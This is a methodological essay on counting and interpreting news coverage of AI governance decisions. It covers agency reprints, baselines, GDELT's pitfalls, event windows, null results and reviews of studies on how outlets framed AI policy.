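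Cagé and colleagues provide some evidence that original work attracts more readers. They estimate that original content made up about a third of French online news but between 45% and 61% of what people read, so copied text still made up a large share of reading. They inferred page views from social media shares, which is reasonable for comparing groups of articles but rough for any single article.

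The table shows the main units, with invented figures for the same week of coverage:

| Unit | Question it answers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Article | How many pages did outlets publish about the decision? | 240 |
| Outlet | How many outlets gave their readers a chance to see it? | 210 |
| Distinct journalistic text | How many pieces of journalism did it prompt? | 52 |
| Story cluster | How many separate happenings did the press cover? | 1 |
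| Estimated audience | How often did people open an article about it? | 252,000 views |

Of these measures, estimated audience is the best for public awareness, but researchers rarely have page views for every outlet. The number of outlets is a practical substitute if researchers also report how many are small sites or share an owner. The number of distinct texts is a better guide to journalistic effort, though it ignores editors' decisions to run agency stories. Those decisions carry some information, since print newspapers in the Dutch data used only 17% of ANP's stories, while online outlets used 58%.

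Comparing article counts for two decisions is especially risky. If the agencies had not covered the invented company, the count would have been 90 instead of 240, even though the policy change and the other reporters' work were the same. An editor at one agency can therefore change the total more than dozens of newsrooms can.

### Outlets that follow one another

The 50 separately written articles may not be independent either. News outlets influence one another's choice of subjects, which researchers call intermedia agenda setting. Reporters read their competitors, and editors who see a story in a prominent newspaper may decide that the subject matters and assign their own reporters to it, without using any of the original text.

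*NRC Handelsblad*, one of the Dutch newspapers that Welbers and colleagues studied, ended its contract with the news agency ANP in 2010 and could no longer reprint ANP's stories. In 2013 it rarely published apparent copies of them, but it still covered many events that ANP had reported first. Its editors may have learned of these events from other newspapers that subscribed to ANP, or covered them independently and published later. Welbers and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which from the articles alone.

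A short gap between two articles does not prove that one copied the other. Cagé and colleagues found that the second French outlet to report a story did so within 22 minutes in half of cases and within about four minutes in a quarter. But 84.5% of the events came from information already in the public domain, such as statements by governments, companies or the police. Outlets that publish within minutes of one another may all be responding to the same announcement. This is probably what happened with events like the White House accord, which reporters learned about at the same time.

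The case is different when a company changes its safety policy without announcing it. If one reporter noticed the new wording on Monday and 49 others wrote about it by Wednesday, most of them probably learned of it from the first article. The count would then reflect 50 decisions to cover the change but only one discovery of it.

Researchers can look for signs that one outlet followed another's story by sorting the articles by publication time and checking for the same unusual details or quotations. They can also search for phrases such as "first reported by", but this will miss many cases. Excluding copies of agency stories, only 3.4% of the French documents named the competitor whose text they had copied, and outlets that borrow only the idea for a story may not give credit any more often.

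The outlet that breaks a story may also affect how quickly others pick it up. In the French data, a second outlet took longest to cover an event when an online-only publication had reported it first. If specialist websites are usually the first to notice changes in AI companies' policies, general newspapers could cover those changes days later, after a short counting period has ended.

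## Baselines and null results

A researcher who has removed the copies and corrected for the query's errors still doesn't know whether 240 articles, or 52 distinct texts, is a lot. That depends on the baseline, which varies with the size of the corpus, the season and other news. A count of zero is even harder to interpret, because a search can find nothing for reasons that have little to do with the press.

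### Kidnappings in Nigeria

On 14 April 2014 the Islamist group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria. A few weeks later FiveThirtyEight, an American data journalism site, published a timeline of Nigerian kidnappings by Mona Chalabi, based on GDELT. The Dish's *An Effort To Eradicate Education, Ctd* (2014) quotes the main figures, which are 25,247 kidnappings in total and a rise from two in 1983 to 3,608 in 2013. Chalabi thought an increase that large was "probably not solely the result of better reporting". GDELT's own blog praised the "great timeline analysis" in *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014).

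Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users and developers, objected on Twitter that the number of news stories feeding the database had grown exponentially. She also noted that a GDELT record reflects a news story, so 649 "kidnappings" meant 649 stories about kidnappings. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* gives the clearest example, the day of the Chibok abduction, for which GDELT held 151 kidnapping records that FiveThirtyEight had presented as 151 kidnappings.

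FiveThirtyEight then published a correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprints in full. The editors admitted that they had data only on media reports, and that any timeline of them had to account for the overall growth in reports. GDELT had also placed reports with no stated location at the centre of Nigeria, which created a false hot spot on a map in a second article. The editors added that GDELT often fails to merge duplicates when reports conflict. Reports of the Chibok abduction gave the number of girls as more than 100, then 200, 130, 234 and finally 276.

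GDELT's compressed event files total 14.3 MB for all of 1979 and 103.2 MB for March 2013 alone, according to Britain's Office for National Statistics. At the March 2013 rate, a full year would take up about 1,240 MB, or 87 times as much as 1979. File size is a crude measure of how much the corpus grew, but it suggests that any type of event would have appeared to increase in the database even if it had become no more common.

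Corpus growth doesn't account for the whole increase, though. Kidnapping records rose about 1,800-fold between 1983 and 2013, so their share of the database rose at least 20-fold. Some of that may reflect more kidnappings, but it could also come from duplicates, Nigerian news sites that GDELT added over the years, or the tiny starting figure. One more record in 1983 would have cut the 1,800-fold rise by a third.

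The totals needed for an adjustment were already available. The GDELT Project publishes daily counts of all its events by date and country so that users can compensate for the growth of online news. Later in May, The Dish's *Not Your Father's Global Uprising* (2014) described how GDELT's co-founder, Kalev Leetaru, had divided the number of protests each month by all events recorded that month. The recent wave of protest then looked less unprecedented than people had assumed.

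FiveThirtyEight added an adjusted version that divides kidnapping records by all GDELT events worldwide. OpenNews objects that this reveals a lot about the biases of international reporting and very little about kidnapping. That is a good objection to using the data to measure crime, but a much weaker one to using them to measure attention, since news reports are then the right thing to count. A worldwide total would be the wrong denominator, though, if GDELT had added many Nigerian outlets, because every Nigerian subject's share would rise. Dividing by all Nigerian records would avoid most of that problem.

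### The change in share

To compare two periods in a corpus that has changed size, the researcher divides one share of coverage by the other:

Change in share = (m₁ / N₁) / (m₀ / N₀)

Here m₁ is the number of matches in the period after the decision, and N₁ is the total number of articles in the corpus in that period. m₀ and N₀ are the same counts for the baseline period.

Suppose that all 240 articles about the invented company came from outlets that the database had collected all year. Those outlets published 350,000 articles that week. In a usual week they publish 300,000, of which 30 match the query. The share of matching articles rose from 10 to 68.6 per 100,000, a 6.9-fold rise, while the raw count rose 8-fold. At the usual share, 350,000 articles would include 35 matches, so the decision added an estimated 205.

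The rise is much smaller for distinct journalistic texts. If the usual 30 articles contain 20 distinct texts, the rise is (52 / 350,000) / (20 / 300,000), or 2.2-fold, so most of the 6.9-fold rise came from reprinting. This calculation leaves copies out of the article counts but includes them in the corpus totals, so it is correct only if copies make up the same proportion of the corpus in both periods. If that proportion rose from 20% to 30%, the corpus would hold 240,000 distinct texts in the usual week and 245,000 in the later one, and the rise would be 2.5-fold.

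An average can also differ a lot from a typical week. A mean of 30 matches over ten weeks could come from nine weeks with 15 matches and one with 165, when the company released a new model. A count of 240 is then only moderately above a total the company had recently reached for another reason. Reporting the median and the highest baseline week along with the mean would show this. A researcher can also run the calculation on weeks when the company did nothing notable, to see how often a large rise appears anyway.

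The ratio isn't meaningful if the baseline is zero, as it will be for a law whose name nobody used before, because any coverage is then an infinite rise. The difference between the two shares is still meaningful, and so is a comparison with earlier laws.

### Choosing the denominator

The same 240 articles can look like a surge or a disappointment depending on the comparison. The figures in this table are all invented:

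| Comparison | Week of the decision | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 240 | 30 | 8.0 |
| Share of all news | 68.6 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 | 6.9 |
| Share of AI news | 2% of 12,000 | 0.5% of 6,000 | 4.0 |
| Comparable decisions | 68.6 per 100,000 | 137 per 100,000, the median for rivals' policy changes | 0.5 |

All news is the best denominator for estimating how much of the total news supply a decision took up. AI news is better for judging whether the decision stood out to people who follow AI. In this example, AI coverage doubled in the same week, perhaps because of a product launch, so the decision's share of it rose less. When a field is growing, a count can rise while its share falls, as in the OECD's data on AI incidents.

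For a question such as whether the press neglected a policy change, coverage of comparable decisions is the most useful baseline, but it is also the hardest to choose because editors treat seemingly similar events very differently. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of disasters favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, estimate that a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of American television coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one.

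An AI law that takes effect in stages has no single date, unlike the signing of an accord. Using signings as the baseline for a compliance deadline would make the deadline look neglected even if it got as much coverage as deadlines usually do.

### Competing stories

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre, and the American networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Eisensee and Strömberg compare these two storms, then test whether other news crowds out disaster coverage, using 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002.

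They needed a measure of competing news that was unrelated to how bad a disaster was, because bigger disasters get more coverage. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and a measure they call news pressure, the median number of minutes that the evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. News pressure reached 16.5 minutes, its highest figure of 1995, on the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder.

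The networks covered only about 10% of the disasters. A disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points when the top three stories took up an average of 2.4 more minutes than usual over the following 40 days, and by about 5 points during the Olympics. The chance that the US government sent relief also fell, by 3 points in the first case and 6 in the second. The timing of earthquakes doesn't depend on the Olympics, so these drops are hard to explain by differences between the disasters themselves. They are strong evidence that low coverage can result from bad timing.

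A website can always publish another page, unlike a half-hour evening broadcast, so competing news may reduce the number of online articles less than it reduced the number of television stories before 2002. It probably still reduces how many people notice those articles.

Other news doesn't always crowd out a story. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days, although they had expected that the media might tire of disasters. A company that changed its safety policy on the day of the White House accord might even have gained coverage, because reporters were already writing about AI safety. To find out, a researcher would need to compare many decisions that coincided with bigger AI stories with many that didn't.

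Decision-makers may also choose a busy news day on purpose. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2021) studied four decades of US executive orders and found that presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other important stories dominated the news. This held only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress, which made criticism more likely. If AI companies time unpopular changes in the same way, weak coverage could be partly a result of that timing, and it would be a mistake to treat the competing news as bad luck.

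News pressure also varies with the season. It tends to be low in May and June and high in September and November, so a baseline from early summer is a poor guide to how editors would treat a small story in the autumn.

### Media storms

Some of the strongest competition for news coverage comes from media storms. *Two faces of media attention* (Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, 2014) counts a surge in coverage as a storm only if attention stays high for a sustained period. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes coverage so heavy that even people who don't follow the news have heard of the event. If an AI decision set off a storm, its article count would be much better evidence of public awareness than usual.

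In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) looked for media storms in 4.2 million online articles that 815 outlets published between April 2020 and December 2021. They used embeddings to group the articles into story clusters. A cluster counted as a storm if its coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3% or more of their articles over three days. Only 98 stories qualified. The average storm had 207.5 articles from 76 outlets and lasted 15 days.

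The invented company's 240 articles would exceed that average, but the comparison is misleading because the corpora differ in size. Litterer and colleagues' corpus took in about 98,000 articles in a typical 15 days, so the average storm made up about 0.21% of the coverage. The invented company's articles made up 0.07% of the coverage in their corpus. They were also spread across 210 outlets, most of which published only one. An outlet that published 200 articles in three days would have needed six on the policy change to reach the 3% mark.

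Storms also raise coverage of related matters. Litterer and colleagues compared the 14 days before each storm with the 14 days after it began, in the outlets that covered it. The share of articles on the storm's broad topic rose by 1.6 percentage points from its earlier average to its later peak, or by 1.1 points excluding the storm's own articles. Comparing an average with a peak exaggerates the rise somewhat, since any fluctuating series peaks above its mean. But the result is still a reason for caution about using AI news as a denominator. If a major decision prompts reporters to write more about AI in general, the numerator and denominator both rise, and the share understates the decision's effect.

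### The event window

The length of the counting period can change the result as much as the choice of denominator. Suppose outlets publish 50,000 articles a day, and 0.01% of them normally cover the topic. After a decision, 240 articles cover it in the first week, 120 of them on the first day, and 60, 40 and 30 cover it in the following three weeks. The topic's share of coverage then rises 24-fold on the first day, 6.9-fold over the first week and 2.6-fold over four weeks. A campaigner and a company spokesperson could therefore quote very different figures that are both correct.

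The best length for the measurement window depends on how long the coverage lasts. Litterer and colleagues found that media storms most often peaked on the first day, and the average storm declined steadily until day 10 and more slowly afterwards. But 13 of the 98 storms peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those led up to a foreseeable climax, such as a verdict, an election or the passage of a bill. An AI law on its way through a legislature would probably fit that pattern, so a window that began with the first report and closed after a week would miss the vote.

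Coverage of smaller events can last only a day. Of the disasters that reached American television, 85% appeared on only one day. Eisensee and Strömberg could still use a window that ran until 40 days after each disaster because they measured only whether it got any coverage. A researcher measuring a rise in coverage over that window would dilute one day of articles with 39 days of ordinary news.

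Their window also opened two days before each disaster, because the news reports some forecast storms and floods in advance. Litterer and colleagues saw a similar early rise in topic coverage before storms began, which may reflect preparation for expected events. AI decisions often become news early too, through drafts, negotiations or leaks. Suppose a reporter obtained the invented company's new policy five days early, and 90 articles on the leak appeared before publication. If the researcher used the week before publication as the baseline, it would contain 120 matches instead of 30, and the 6.9-fold rise would shrink to 1.7-fold.

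To avoid this, the researcher can date the event from the first report and take the baseline from weeks well before it. That works poorly for legislation such as the EU's AI Act, which reporters covered for years before the final vote. For such a law, it may only be practical to compare stages of the process with one another or with the same stages of other laws.

### Five ways to find nothing

A search that finds no coverage, or no change in it, is a null result. It can arise in five ways, which call for different checks:

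| Cause | Invented example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage | No outlet reports the policy change | Rule out the other four |
| Coverage outside the corpus | Two newsletters report it, and the corpus has neither | Search a second corpus and the outlets' own sites |
| Coverage that the query missed | Articles mention only the company's "testing rules" | Search more broadly and read a sample |
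| Coverage too small to detect | Eight articles join a usual 30 | Narrow the query and lengthen the baseline |
| A rise hidden by other news | An election cuts routine articles from 30 to 5, while 25 report the change | Read the matches and check rival companies' coverage |

Only the first cause means that the press ignored the decision. The last two are easy to overlook because the search does return articles. If matches arrive independently at an average of 30 a week, the weekly count will usually vary by chance between about 20 and 41, so eight extra articles would not stand out. In the election example, the total is the usual 30, although five-sixths of the articles are about the decision.

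### Positive controls

Laboratory scientists check that a test works by running it on a sample that they know contains the substance they are looking for. The equivalent here is to search for a decision that outlets are known to have covered, using the same corpus, dates and query rules. If that search also finds nothing, the first null result is not evidence that outlets ignored the decision. A control search for the third week of June 2025 would have exposed the gap that Klimin documented in GDELT's files for that month.

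Litterer and colleagues' data show why a very prominent story can make a good control. To limit computation, their program ignored names that appeared in more than 20,000 articles when it looked for links between stories. George Floyd's name appeared in more than 80,000, so the corpus contains no storm specifically about his death, although it was among the biggest stories of 2020. Litterer and colleagues report this gap, but a researcher who used a similar method without checking could conclude that the press had shown little interest.

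A famous event is too easy to find to be a good control for most other purposes. Finding the White House accord shows that the corpus was working that week and includes some major outlets, but not that the same method would find a policy change that three technology sites reported. To test that, the researcher needs controls that received about as much coverage, such as earlier policy changes that a few specialist outlets reported.

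One control isn't enough either. Suppose the researcher lists ten small decisions known to have been covered and the method finds all ten. A method that missed 26% of such decisions would still find all ten about once in 20 tries, so a miss rate of up to 26% remains plausible. The controls should also come from outside the corpus being tested, such as from the outlets' own websites, because a list drawn from the corpus contains only decisions that the corpus covered.

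### Estimating what both sources missed

To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist can net some, mark them, release them and cast the net again. If half of the second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish. Cook, Blas and colleagues, in *Two Wrongs Make a Right*, use this comparison to explain their method for estimating how many events go unreported when two news sources overlap. In its simplest form:

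Estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose a researcher has a list of 40 AI governance decisions. Corpus A covers 24 of them, corpus B covers 20, and 16 appear in both. The estimated number of decisions with coverage is 24 × 20 / 16, or 30. The two corpora together cover 28, so about two of the 12 decisions that seemed to have no coverage probably had some. The method can't identify which two. It also can't be applied to a single decision that neither corpus covers, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

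The estimate assumes that neither source reports events that didn't happen and that the sources miss events independently. GDELT's raw event records violate the first assumption, so the researcher has to check the matches before making the estimate. News databases rarely meet the second, because they favour many of the same large outlets and hold the same agency stories. Their overlap is then larger than chance would produce, so the estimated total is too low, and more than two of the 12 decisions may have had coverage.

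Cook and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each source's chance of missing an event depend on known features, such as the event's distance from a reporter's office. The sources then need to be independent only after allowing for those features. In one of their simulations, the two sources missed about 35% and 20% of events, and the misses were related to the factor under study. Confidence intervals from a standard model that ignored the misses never contained the true effect. Comparisons of which kinds of AI decisions get into the news could have a similar problem, because a database may miss state laws more often than federal ones, and researchers could mistake that for editors' lack of interest in state laws.

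### What zero matches can rule out

Suppose the invented company makes a second, smaller policy change, and a search finds no articles about it in the following week. The controls worked, so the researcher trusts the method. But the researcher still can't conclude that the expected amount of coverage was zero, because a decision that would usually get one or two articles will sometimes get none.

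The simplest model assumes that articles appear independently at some average rate. If λ articles are expected in a week, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ, which is 37% when λ is 1, 14% when it is 2 and 5% when it is 3. A week with no matches is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of up to 3 articles.

The upper bound of 3 expected articles after a search with no matches assumes that the query would find every relevant article. If its recall is 60%, only 60% of the expected articles would match, so the bound rises to 3 / 0.6, or 5. Searching more weeks lowers the bound on the weekly average. With perfect recall, no matches in four weeks would put that bound at 0.75 articles a week.

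Copying weakens the bound considerably, because articles don't appear independently when dozens of outlets reprint one agency story. If each story typically appears in ten versions, the independent unit is the story, and zero matches are consistent with an expected count of up to 3 stories, or 30 articles. With 60% recall, these limits rise to 5 stories and 50 articles, since a query that misses one copy will usually miss the others.

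A confidence level may seem odd for a complete search. If the corpus holds every article its outlets published and the query is perfect, a null result means those outlets certainly published nothing on the decision. Confidence levels usually apply to random samples, such as opinion polls, where every member of the population had a known chance of selection. News corpora consist of outlets that somebody chose or that software could reach, so the bound can't describe the news outside them.

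The calculation needs a model of a coverage rate. The bound of 3 applies to the average number of articles that these outlets would publish about such a decision if the same week could happen many times, with different competing stories and editorial choices. Nobody can observe that average, and the bound is only as reliable as the assumptions that the average exists and that articles arrive as the model describes. If the corpus lacks the specialist sites that follow AI policy most closely, the bound is still 3, but it doesn't cover those sites.

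### Testing for a negligible change

When some coverage exists, the null result is usually a rise too small to be statistically significant. Researchers often report this as "no change", but a small or noisy data set can produce it even if coverage rose a lot. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead assumes that the change was large enough to matter and checks whether the data rule that out.

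This requires the researcher to define "large enough to matter" before seeing the result. Otherwise the researcher would be tempted to choose a threshold that the data happened to rule out. The threshold should depend on the study's purpose. A company's press office might care about a 25% rise in coverage. A much higher threshold may be reasonable for public debate, since small rises from a low base probably reach few people, but nobody has established the right figure for AI policy.

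Suppose the researcher decides in advance that a change of less than 50% either way is negligible, meaning a ratio to baseline between 0.67 and 1.5. The query finds 33 articles in the week after a decision, against an average of 30 over ten baseline weeks, in a corpus that stays the same size. The ratio is 1.1. If articles arrive independently, its 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.49. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test checks each end separately at the usual 5% level.) The interval falls barely within the limits, so the researcher can report that any change was negligible by the standard set in advance. With a limit of 25%, the same data would have failed the test.

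Real coverage usually varies more than this model predicts, because of reprints and unrelated news about the company. If the natural variation were twice as large, the interval would run from about 0.60 to 2.01. The count would still be 33 and the ratio still 1.1, but the data would be consistent with anything from a 40% fall in coverage to a doubling.

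## Studies of how the news covered AI governance decisions

Most published studies of AI news examine how outlets discuss the technology, for example whether they stress its risks or its benefits. Few can show whether outlets reported a particular law, pledge or company policy. Whether a study can do so usually depends on how it selects its articles. The average tone of a general collection of AI news would be much the same whether it held hundreds of reports on a new law or none.

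### Windows around 11 milestones

Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News*, looked for changes in coverage around 11 governance milestones. They searched GDELT for articles from November 2022 to June 2026 that matched one of 34 terms for generative AI and had at least one sign that they were about governance, such as a policy keyword, one of GDELT's themes or a relevant phrase in the web address. This gave them 1,116,091 articles, about 25,000 a month.

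Couaran and colleagues then sorted the articles by frame, meaning the angle from which an article presents its subject. They used six frames: innovation and opportunity, risk and safety, regulation and governance, rights and privacy, economic competition and labour, and misinformation and integrity. To be assigned a frame, an article had to contain a term from that frame's keyword list, and its embedding had to be closer to typical examples of the frame than to examples of its opposite. Only 40.8% of the articles met both conditions for at least one frame.

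One reason may be that GDELT doesn't supply article text. Couaran and colleagues assigned frames using the names and direct quotations that GDELT extracts, so a report that explained a new law entirely in the journalist's own words would contain little they could use. Their keyword lists also have 318 terms for English but an average of about 80 for each of the other eight languages. The method may therefore detect frames more often in English articles.

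Couaran and colleagues compared equal periods before and after each milestone. The periods were 90 days long, or shorter if another milestone fell within that time. Eight milestones had periods of at least 21 days, and the researchers treat the other three as indicative only.

Ending a window at the next milestone keeps out that milestone's coverage but not lingering coverage of the previous one. If two milestones are 30 days apart with none between them, those 30 days are the "after" period of the first and the "before" period of the second. Lingering coverage of the first then raises the baseline for the second and makes its effect look smaller. Some AI governance decisions are even closer together. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK opened its AI Safety Summit, so this rule would leave only two days for the order's "after" period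 and the summit's "before" period.

The data include the number of articles on each side of a milestone and the share with each frame. The number is closer to a measure of coverage than the share is, but it includes articles that don't mention the milestone. The share can move in the opposite direction from coverage. Suppose the corpus has 10,000 articles in the month before a law passes, 1,700 of them with the regulation frame, and 20,000 in the month after, 3,000 of them with that frame. The share falls from 17% to 15%, although outlets published 76% more articles with the frame.

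Couaran and colleagues found the regulation frame in 16.6% of the articles, but they acknowledge that this figure is probably too high because they selected articles using much of the same vocabulary that identifies the frame. They therefore treat comparisons between frames as showing relative emphasis, not how common each frame is in the news.

The data also include a monthly score for each frame. The table compares the regulation score in the months of four steps in the passage of the EU's AI Act with the score a month earlier:

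| Step | Month before | Month of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators reach agreement, December 2023 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| European Parliament adopts the law, March 2024 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Council of the EU approves it, May 2024 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| The law enters into force, August 2024 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The score peaked at 2.13 in February 2023, more than a year before the law passed. It fell slightly in the month of the parliamentary vote and rose for the two later steps, which were largely formalities. This is weak evidence about how much attention each step got, because every other article about AI policy in the same month also affects the score. A reader could not tell from the scores alone which month Parliament adopted the law.

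The corpus period also includes the gap in GDELT's files from mid-June to early July 2025 that Klimin documented. The missing days would lower the article count in any window that includes them, but would affect frame shares less.

### The AI Act in European news

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, runs Europe Media Monitor, a news monitoring system that follows more than 25,000 websites. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used it to collect 293,729 articles published by mainstream media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. They also collected 4,813 articles from "unverified sources", sites that EU officials or fact-checkers had identified as likely to spread false information.

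Mainstream coverage of generative AI stayed below 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022 and was twelve times higher by June 2023. It peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025.

The search terms had to appear in an article's title or roughly its first 300 characters. They covered generative AI and language models in 32 languages but did not include "AI Act". The search would have missed an article headlined "Parliament adopts AI Act" that mentioned generative AI only in its tenth paragraph. The Greek terms also included the general phrase for artificial intelligence, which probably explains why one of the main story clusters for May 2023 is about Greece using AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

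Of everything in the report, the clusters of similar articles come closest to showing whether a decision was news. Software formed the clusters, each with at least five articles, and a language model wrote a title for each one from its headlines. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list the main clusters for months with unusually heavy reporting. These include Parliament's agreement on its negotiating position in June 2023 and the law's adoption in May 2024, as well as other governance stories, such as the G7 countries' talks on AI rules in April and May 2023.

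The political agreement of December 2023 and the parliamentary vote of March 2024 aren't in the list, because neither month was among the peaks. Outlets covered both events, and Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues cite articles about them elsewhere in the report. February 2025, when the law's first bans took effect, is in the list, but none of its clusters is named after the law. The closest are the AI summit in Paris and a general cluster on efforts to regulate AI. The list is only a selection, so a smaller cluster about the bans may have existed.

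Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also classified articles by 14 frames. Economic and policy frames were common, and outlets in EU countries particularly emphasized the need for regulation. Fewer than 30% of mainstream articles were negative in tone. These results describe how outlets discussed generative AI, but they are little help in judging whether the press followed any particular step of the law.

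*Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) searched four widely read Spanish news sites, *El País*, *El Mundo*, *El Español* and *El Diario*, for articles published between January 2020 and August 2024 that used a variant of the Act's name. The search found 306 items before duplicates, fragments and items with too little text to analyse were removed. That is an average of at most about 1.4 items a month per site, which is low for a law that covers the whole EU. Total coverage was probably higher, because the search would miss articles that described the law without naming it.

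Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez then coded passages by theme and tone. Risks were the most common theme, with 488 of the 3,965 passages coded by theme, and 473 passages were about legal implications. Only 40 were about digital sovereignty, the EU's aim of controlling its own technology and data. Corporate lobbying came up in 79 passages and digital rights activism in 62. *El Diario* quoted several campaign groups directly, while *El Español* mentioned none.

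The tone results are more relevant to public debate. Of 3,334 passages, 1,094 had a critical tone, 1,056 a positive tone and only 49 (1.5%) an explanatory tone. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that the coverage seemed aimed more at politicians, experts and interested organisations than at the people the law is meant to protect. This is plausible, but they studied only the articles, not who read them. Their coders reached 100% agreement only after several rounds of discussion, so that figure doesn't show how often they would have agreed when working separately.

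Both studies end before the stage of the law that may affect companies most. On 2 August 2026, new transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content took effect, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand information and access to models, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Couaran and colleagues' corpus stops in June 2026, so it, too, can't show whether attention had faded by the time these rules applied.

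### From 921,057 links to 31,252 articles

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI risks the news covered in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They also published a broader study, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, which covers 27 countries. Both used English-language articles that GDELT found between January 2022 and October 2024. The table shows how many were left at each stage:

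| Stage | Six countries | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Links from GDELT that match an AI keyword | 921,057 | 1,218,058 |
| On a Media Cloud list of news outlets | 178,172 | 235,636 |
| From outlets with a usable political rating | not applied | 163,314 |
| Text retrieved | 31,252 | 42,853 |
| Describes an effect of AI | 20,935 | 32,439 |
| Describes a negative effect | 12,385 | 16,312 |

The outlet filter, which was meant to exclude corporate blogs, aggregators and press release sites, removed about 81% of the links in both studies. Without such a filter, a count of AI articles in GDELT would have been about five times as high. The filter probably removed some real local news as well, because its list contains only 1,064 outlets across 177 countries.

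In the six-country study, the researchers could then download only 17.5% of the remaining articles, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls and registration pages. This left 31,252 articles, or 3.4% of the original links. They came from sites that were free to read, so the results may not apply to subscription newspapers.

The keywords could also have affected the comparison between countries. Thirty-one of the 40 came from *The New York Times*, and the other nine came from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A search based largely on one American newspaper's vocabulary might miss more articles in India or South Africa than in the United States.

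Allaham and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that described an effect of AI, summarise the negative effects and sort them into seven risk categories. People found an effect in 77% of a sample of 300 articles, while the model found one in 67% of the full set. The sample's margin of error is about five points, so the model probably missed some articles that described an effect. It did better at sorting effects into categories, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of .90.

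The main differences between countries were as follows. An article could fall into more than one category, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
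| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

In every country, the least covered category was the risk of people relying too much on AI or losing control over their own choices. Company safety policies mostly concern another category, the failures and safety limits of AI systems. That category was not among the leading ones either, although its share reached about a fifth in Israel and the United States, where it was highest.

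Coverage also differed by political leaning. Among American outlets, 43.1% of articles from right-wing sites covered malicious use, compared with 36.2% from left-wing sites. Right-wing sites also covered discrimination more often (36.1% against 24.9%), but they described different harms. They worried about AI that was biased against conservatives or that the government used to suppress speech, while left-wing sites covered biased mortgage decisions and a pregnant woman's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. A count of articles about "AI discrimination" would combine these different concerns. Right-wing sites supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so their percentages could easily be off by four or five points.

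In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that outlets gave the most attention to harm to society, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks, such as human extinction, ranked fifth of the six types, ahead of environmental risks.

Neither study can show whether outlets covered a governance decision. An article about a new AI law would stay in the data only if it described a harm, and the model would then have classified it by that harm. If Australian outlets wrote heavily about deepfakes because their government was banning some of them, the results would show a higher share for malicious use but not that the law was the reason.

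### How unusual is cautious AI news?

Studies of risk coverage can make AI look like a special case when an outlet covers everything the same way. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) tested for this by comparing AI articles with articles on other subjects. They searched Factiva for AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The search returned 48,201 articles, including irrelevant ones about Air India. Piper and Pearman kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of the three main topics and drew 4,000 comparison articles from the rejected ones.

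Two language models stated the moral of each story and rated its tone. They rated 33.1% of North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% of those from the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8%. North American outlets were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to give AI stories a cautionary moral, though this gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for tone.

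Piper and Pearman conclude that the caution largely reflects a general negativity in North American news. The comparison with other subjects is good evidence for that. The adjusted figure is harder to interpret. Stories with a cautionary moral usually have a negative tone, so adjusting for tone could remove some of the real concern about AI along with the general negativity. Agreement between the two models on which keywords best summed up the morals was also only modest.

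A government or company that used critical coverage as a sign of public resistance to a decision would need to make the same kind of comparison. A critical article in an American newspaper is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than the same article in an outlet that is usually positive.

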